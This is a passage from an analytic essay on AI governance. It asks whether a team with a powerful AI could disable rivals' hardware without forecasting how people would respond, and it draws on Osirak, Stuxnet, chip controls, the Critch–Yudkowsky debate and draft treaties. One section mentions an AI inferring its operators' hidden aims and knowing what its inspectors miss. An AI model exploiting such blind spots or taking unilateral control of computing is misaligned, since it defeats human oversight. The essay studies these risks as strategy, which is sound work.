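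Still, the controls have probably slowed China's AI development somewhat, though their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed between 2022 and 2026. Training AI on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering, and leading Chinese developers still seek Nvidia's. The Standard reports that the latest rules have largely cut off these developers' access to newer and more powerful chips. Even so, companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released models that worry their American rivals.

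### How the cases compare

| Case | Physical success | Response foreseen? | Set-back time | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Complete: Israel destroyed the reactor | Protests, yes; the covert weapons programme, apparently not | Disputed: anything from none to about ten years | 11 deaths and a larger, hidden programme |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Partial: about 1,000 broken centrifuges | The plan depended on Iran not noticing | First estimates three years or more, later ones months | The worm spread to computers in other countries; Iran may have learned its weaknesses |
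| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Severe damage to plants; fate of the uranium unknown | Partly: Iran had threatened to move the uranium | First estimates from months to many years; no visible repairs after 16 months | Deaths, missile attacks and the loss of inspections |
| US chip controls, since 2022 (denial, not destruction) | Partial: fewer advanced chips reached China legally | Partly: Huang predicted more Chinese chips, but Washington reversed its own policy | No agreed estimate | Smuggling, rented computing abroad and support for Chinese chipmakers |

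Four cases are too few to support a general rule. Fuhrmann, a political scientist who surveyed attacks on nuclear facilities, notes that such attacks are relatively rare. The cases are also not a fair sample, because sabotage that worked and stayed secret would be missing. Other cases could look more encouraging. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor openly rebuilt it. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years, partly so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could ignore it without losing face. The raid may be the best example of a lasting physical effect, and it depended on predicting how Assad's pride would affect his response.

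All the attackers and targets in these cases were states. A private company whose computers were disabled could not retaliate by closing a shipping route, so it might give in sooner than Iran. But the team that disabled them might not have an army either, and its members could be arrested at home, a risk Israel's pilots did not face.

None of the attackers had technology as powerful as a superhuman AI might provide. Israel's bombs could not reach Iran's deepest sites, and a senior American general told senators that American bombs could not destroy the deep sites at Isfahan. Machines that found every hidden plant and kept it closed would prevent many of the responses in the table. But they would not have kept the Strait of Hormuz open, because Iran responded to an attack on its nuclear programme and its leaders by stopping oil tankers.

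One argument that human responses decided these outcomes is that the attackers usually achieved most of the physical effect they wanted, and the length of the delay then depended on Saddam's budget, whether Iran chose to rebuild, and how many smugglers would take the risk. It also depended on people on the attacker's own side. A planner in 2022 who predicted China's response perfectly would still have been wrong about the chip controls unless they also predicted that a later American president would allow H200 sales to China.

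Those who think the delay was worthwhile can reply that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 and that Iran is not known to have built one since. The attackers misjudged a lot but may still have gained time, which can be useful in ways nobody planned. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and provoke a much stronger coalition into attacking his nuclear programme. A team that disabled computing hardware to finish its alignment research would already have a planned use for the time.

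That reply is more convincing for a team that needs a few more months than for one that needs six years. The team with the longer plan must know before it acts that the delay will last, and American officials disagreed even after the 2025 bombing about whether they had gained months or years. It must also accept the consequences of the response, which for Iran's neighbours and the world's oil buyers have so far included a war and a closed strait.

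## Can anything take the place of prediction?

States with large intelligence services misjudged how Iraq, Iran and China would respond to them, and a small team with a new AI is unlikely to do better. The team might prefer a plan that works however people respond. It could try to finish before anyone reacts, work where nobody lives, or prepare for the worst response instead of the most likely one. It could also have human operators handle everything that involves people while the AI does the engineering, or get people's agreement first. Each approach removes the need for some forecasts but still relies on assumptions about people.

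### Finishing before anyone can react

People who want to stop a plan must notice it, decide what to do and then do it. If a government would need a week for each step, it cannot stop a machine that finishes its work in a day. The planner only has to estimate the minimum time these steps would take, which is much easier than predicting what the government would decide.

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* imagined an extreme case where a team has a safe superintelligence and a rival's unsafe one is a day behind. The commenter preferred options that needed nobody's cooperation, such as having the AI stop the rival system and do nothing else. They thought that using the day to frighten governments into regulating AI would produce only "20 hours of headless chicken flailing". This reasoning still assumes that no government can pass and enforce a law in a day, but that prediction is reliable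 and doesn't require an understanding of psychology.

Most plans would need much longer than a day, because someone has to build the machine. Another commenter, who has worked on hardware and software systems, estimated that thinking of a solution takes less than 1 per cent of the effort. The rest goes on building it, finding out why it doesn't work and building it again. Ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the recent chip shortage, and some took a year during it. A factory for a new kind of machine would need permits, contractors and billions of dollars. Competitors would wonder what the factory was for, and its technicians might talk about their work outside it.

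A fast act therefore depends on a long period of secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the project independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. If 20 people know for six months, the chance of keeping the secret is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If 200 people know for two years, it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. The team can improve these odds by choosing loyal people, but then it has to predict who will stay loyal.

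In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that people would react to a team's intention to carry out a pivotal act long before the act itself. Staff who left would tell others that the team was willing to disable competitors' hardware. Other developers would then fear for their property, and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. Critch also expects the team to feel pressure to act before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, which would leave less time to find out whether its own AI was safe.

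Speed also doesn't prevent people from responding afterwards. Israel's aircraft needed only minutes to bomb the Osirak reactor, but Iraq spent the next decade on a covert weapons programme. The uploaded researchers are an exception, because they would keep getting further ahead of anyone still deciding how to respond.

### Working where nobody lives

A team could also work where there is nobody to disturb. Mars is attractive for this reason, but the main limit of this approach is that the team still depends on people on Earth to pay for, supply and license the work.

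People may also object to what happens in a place they never visit. In 1966 France began testing nuclear weapons at remote Pacific atolls with almost no inhabitants to object, but governments and campaigners thousands of kilometres away did. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the fallout, and New Zealand sent navy ships towards the test site in protest. France moved its tests underground, but the protests continued. In 1985 French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour before it could sail to the atolls, killing a photographer.

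A remote site can even make a response more likely. A team that put its computers on an empty island would face fewer complaints from neighbours, but a government that wanted to bomb the computers would have one less reason to hold back. The same is true of the remote data centres that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

Isolation works best for tasks whose effects stay where the work is done, such as landing a probe or testing a dangerous material. The team could also do the early stages of a pivotal task in isolation, for example by building a brain scanner on the island. But like the settlers on Mars, the team could not restrain other developers without dealing with them and their governments.

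### Preparing for the worst response

A planner who distrusts probabilities can list the possible responses, work out how each would affect each plan, and choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule in the 1940s.

In an invented example, plan A disables every rival's hardware at once. Plan B uses a machine at a known site to give the team's researchers a lead of several years. The numbers are scores for how good each outcome is, on an arbitrary scale.

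| Response | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acquiesce | 10 | 3 |
| Governments retaliate | −20 | 1 |
| Somebody seizes the project (at first left off the list) | −20 | −30 |

Suppose the planner has considered only two responses, acquiescence and retaliation, and that governments acquiesce with probability p. Plan A then has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, and plan B has an expected value of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Plan A is better only if 28p > 21, so p must exceed 75 per cent. Somebody would have to judge whether governments were that likely to acquiesce, because there is no such figure in the record of past attacks.

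Worst-case planning avoids that judgement. The worst result is −20 under plan A and 1 under plan B, so the planner chooses B for any p below 100 per cent.

The choice reverses if the planner adds seizure of the project to the list of things people might do, even though the machines are the same. Under plan A, the machine has already done its work, so a seizure is about as bad as retaliation. Under plan B, whoever takes the site gets a working machine that can be used for years. The worst result is now −20 under A and −30 under B, so the planner chooses A.

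The new choice may also be a bad one. If acquiescence has a probability of 60 per cent, retaliation 39 per cent and seizure 1 per cent, plan A has an expected value of −2 and plan B of about 1.9. The planner gives up the much better plan because of a response that has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Leaving a response off the list treats it as impossible, while including it treats it as certain whenever it is the worst response to a plan. Listing every possible response doesn't solve this, because if nuclear war is on the list and would score −100 under either plan, the two plans tie and the rule gives no guidance. Somebody has to decide which responses are credible enough to include, and that takes at least a coarse model of humans.

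A related rule measures how far each plan falls short of the best available plan for the same response. Plan A's largest shortfall is 21 points, when governments retaliate. Plan B's shortfall is 7 points if they acquiesce and 10 if somebody seizes the project. A planner who minimises the largest shortfall therefore chooses B whether or not seizure is considered. But if seizure under plan B scored −45 instead of −30, B's shortfall would be 25 and the planner would switch to A. This rule is less sensitive to an omitted response, but the planner must still know how bad each response would be.

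Cryptographers do plan for the worst case without predicting how attackers will behave. They assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key, and they ask what anyone with a given amount of computing power could do. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so if the cipher has no shortcut, the attacker's motives make no difference.

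This works because an attacker can do only a few kinds of thing to a cipher, such as reading messages, altering them and making calculations. An attacker who can't break the cipher may still trick somebody into revealing the key. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a commenter remarked that researchers keep publishing ingenious attacks on hardware while real attackers leave infected USB drives for employees to plug in. The commenter also thought engineers could make some devices practically impossible to hack by using code that nobody can change, several computers that check one another and very few inputs. Another participant doubted that a system watching the world for dangerous AI could be built this way, since it would need many inputs and frequent updates.

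A physical task in a populated world has the same problem as that monitoring system, because people can affect it in too many ways to list. Some of the cryptographers' method still applies. An engineer can calculate the minimum number of months people would need to replace the world's AI chips, whatever they wanted, because the factories can only work so fast. An AI without human models could do such calculations well.

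Knowing the limits of what people can do removes the need to predict what they will do only if the plan would work even if they did everything they could. A good cipher meets this condition because it can withstand the strongest attacker anyone expects. But governments acting together could stop almost any team that did not yet have overwhelming power, so a team that expected them to do everything they could would never begin. To go ahead, the team must assume that some governments won't use the power they have, which is a prediction about their motives.

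### Leaving people to the operators

The team could instead divide the work, so that the AI does the engineering and the operators deal with the people it affects. Shah pointed out that people would then have to come up with the plan. The operators would also have to predict how people would react to a machine that the operators themselves may not understand. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a team that needs an AI for a pivotal act is relying on it to do things the team could not have worked out alone.

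Operators can judge a machine's effects without knowing how it works. Most drivers could not design an engine, but they know that it is noisy and burns petrol. The difficulty comes when they are wrong about what the machine will do. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the crew died. More than 30 million people in Japan then signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Even with perfect knowledge of Japan, American diplomats could have failed to foresee this reaction, because the original mistake was in physics.

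An AI that knows only engineering could help by listing the machine's physical effects: how much power it draws, what it gives off, what an outsider could detect and how it might fail. It would have more trouble listing what else people could do with the machine, because that depends on what they want. The operators can ask about a particular misuse, but only if they think of it.

The AI can also learn something about people from the operators' questions. Suppose the operators ask for a brain scanner, then ask whether it could fit in an ordinary lorry, whether it could run without mains electricity and whether a satellite could detect its heat. Each is an engineering question, but together they suggest that somebody is looking for the scanner and that the operators want to hide it. Twenty yes-or-no requirements could carry up to 20 bits of information, enough to pick out one set of wishes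 from about a million.

A system that knew nothing else about people might not interpret the questions in this way, but it could still learn which requests tend to follow one another, much as Blevins and Quigley's program learned chemists' habits from molecules. The operators would reveal more by rejecting designs, because each rejection shows the AI a fault they can see. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about an AI that knows what its inspectors miss therefore applies here too.

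The operators could write out all their requirements in advance, or put each question to a fresh copy of the AI that has no memory of the others. But operators who write everything in advance can't correct a mistaken requirement, and a fresh copy can't build on earlier work. At best, these measures would keep the AI's model of people as coarse as those a behaviourist genie may use, but the AI would still have such a model.

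Somebody must also predict what the operators will do. Critch points out that the head of an AI company would have reason to worry about developers who are willing to invade other companies' property for the greater good. Those developers might disagree with the company about what the greater good is, and "slip out with a thumb drive" to use the AI against their employer. An AI without human models couldn't warn the company which developers would do this.

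### Asking for agreement first

A team that asks people for their agreement doesn't have to guess whether they object. Critch thinks a developer who wants to end the danger from AI should start by asking. He has heard dozens of people argue instead that the first group to build a safe advanced AI should unilaterally use it to disable other projects' hardware. They reason that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the other projects are allowed to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI.

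Critch accepts both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first group doesn't have to do everything itself. The group would probably have other surprising systems well before it had such a powerful AI. It could show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

Critch also expects the intention to act alone to damage the team from within. As the team grows, its members will know one another less well, and a new recruit who voices an ordinary doubt may look like a traitor. He expects other institutions to stop cooperating with the team. He objects to AI developers planning to build an emergency means of shutting down computers that run an out-of-control AI, but not to humanity having one.

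*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes how many institutions might share the work. Critch's simplified example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can shut down equipment running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He does not claim that the process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would constantly be alarming everyone else.

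Yudkowsky replied that having humanity build the emergency shutdown capability sounded "obviously impossible in real life", and told Critch to start with something much easier, a ban on gain-of-function research. This research can make viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and governments had not banned it despite frightening demonstrations. Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side in a bet, but that giving up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate was not productive.

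Yudkowsky also argued that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch described it vaguely. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. This is a serious gap in Critch's example, because although countries that join have said what they will do, the plan also depends on countries that don't join, and somebody would have to predict how they would respond to pressure.

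John Wentworth, another safety researcher, accepted that aiming for a unilateral act would cause problems but thought Critch had failed to compare it with the alternatives. Wentworth believed it would make success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch replied that people who analyse the act alone forget that nobody can prepare for it without causing fear. Neither calculated the size of that effect, so their disagreement rests on different intuitions about how companies and governments behave.

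About a year after his first comment, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit as a forecaster, because the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping dangerous AI work. Another commenter had suggested that the comparison with gain-of-function research might mislead, because a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, and a government might respond more strongly to an AI that could overthrow it.

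Other participants looked for a compromise. One suggested that a group with a safe AI should first try to persuade governments and keep a unilateral act in reserve, but feared that this plan could easily turn into the unilateral act. Another imagined a contract in which developers promise, in return for good treatment, to stop their own work if the first to succeed asks them to. The winner would then need to restrain only those who refused to sign. But it would also need to know which signatories would keep their promise, since a developer about to lose the race would have the most to gain from breaking it.

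### Force that people can predict

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, April 2026) argues that only states acting through law can stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote it after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He says such attacks are useless as well as wrong, because if one company closed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make the next discovery a few months later. He adds that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people a superintelligence might kill.

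A ban would have to apply everywhere. If only Iceland allowed the work, a superintelligence built there would be as dangerous to everyone else as one built next door. Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He accepts that this depends on force, but wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the penalties for not paying tax.

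A team that plans a surprise attack must forecast how everyone will respond. When a state announces a rule in advance, developers have to do the predicting instead, which is easy because the state has told them what it will do. If the penalty is clear and certain, most developers will probably avoid it, and the state doesn't need to know much about any particular developer.

The state still has to predict how those who might defy it will act. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an illegal data centre. He would have other governments plainly warn North Korea to close the data centre, then destroy it with conventional weapons if North Korea refused. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for its leaders, "and they probably know that". The policy includes a forecast of how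 a few North Korean leaders would react, and if that forecast is wrong, the strike could start a nuclear war.

He argues for plain warnings by citing two cases in which leaders may have misread vague ones. By one account, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took polite British messages as a sign that Britain would give way. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. Plainer language might have helped in both cases. But a warning works only if its target believes it, so the writer has to imagine how that person will take it.

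A reader of the essay also objected to treating states as the natural source of predictable force. Some governments apply their own rules capriciously, and people with no legal recourse against them can't avoid punishment by learning the rules.

Yudkowsky's best precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow their spread because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting the bomb. A smaller case also surprised him. When the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country, and they later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulation. He admits that politicians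 can be more sensible than he once expected, which gives some support to Critch's hope that outsiders would help.

The essay does not directly answer those who still favour a pivotal act. It argues against lone violence because the rest of the industry would carry on. That argument may not apply to a team with a superhuman AI, which might be able to stop the whole industry at once. But people would neither predict that team's force nor be able to avoid it, and Yudkowsky thinks they have good reason to fear such force.

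### Draft treaties and their negotiators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal for such a law. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

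The limit on chips is similar to the limit cryptographers assume on an attacker's computing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the formats commonly used for training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 of them would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors therefore don't have to know whether the owner of 16 chips is honest, because a dishonest owner could do little training with them.

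Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today (16 × 3⁴). The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors can count chips without psychology, but finding out what researchers are working on requires judging who is lying and who might report a colleague.

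Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so each country would also carry out its own checks. These checks could expose a secret project but could not stop a government that broke the agreement openly. To stop such a government, the coalition would rely on sanctions and, if necessary, on disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues say that it is hard to predict how well this would work and that governments do not yet have the political will to try it.

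A treaty that holds today may fail when one party wants to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which no signatory can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. He studied treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single state can withdraw.

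Each way of ending an AI treaty requires its own forecasts. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal would spend the treaty period preparing to race. A panel of experts could decide when AI is safe, but a government might refuse to join if it thought the panel would overrule it. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining signatories would have time to respond to an outsider that had begun to build one. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits, and he would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He says that deciding which features matter most requires modelling what the signatories want. Negotiators would need detailed models of people to do this well.

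Such forecasts can go badly wrong. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes for the first formal talks with China on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

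In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of accidents but not to agree on comprehensive rules. Even notification would require both governments to make their companies report serious incidents and to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

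A ban looked unlikely in late November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Trump also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. One member of Congress has called for a ban, but a team might have to wait a very long time for both governments to agree.

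If governments did reach a verified agreement, it would reduce the need for prediction as well as shift some of it to their negotiators. Negotiators can ask the other side what it wants and try again if they misjudge the answer, whereas a team that has disabled a rival's chips has no second attempt. Once inspections began, each government could also replace some of its guesses about the other's intentions with evidence about chips. An AI that knew only physics could help design the inspection equipment. But somebody would still have to predict, without that AI's help, whether the parties would sign the agreement and stay in it, and how they would treat a country that refused.
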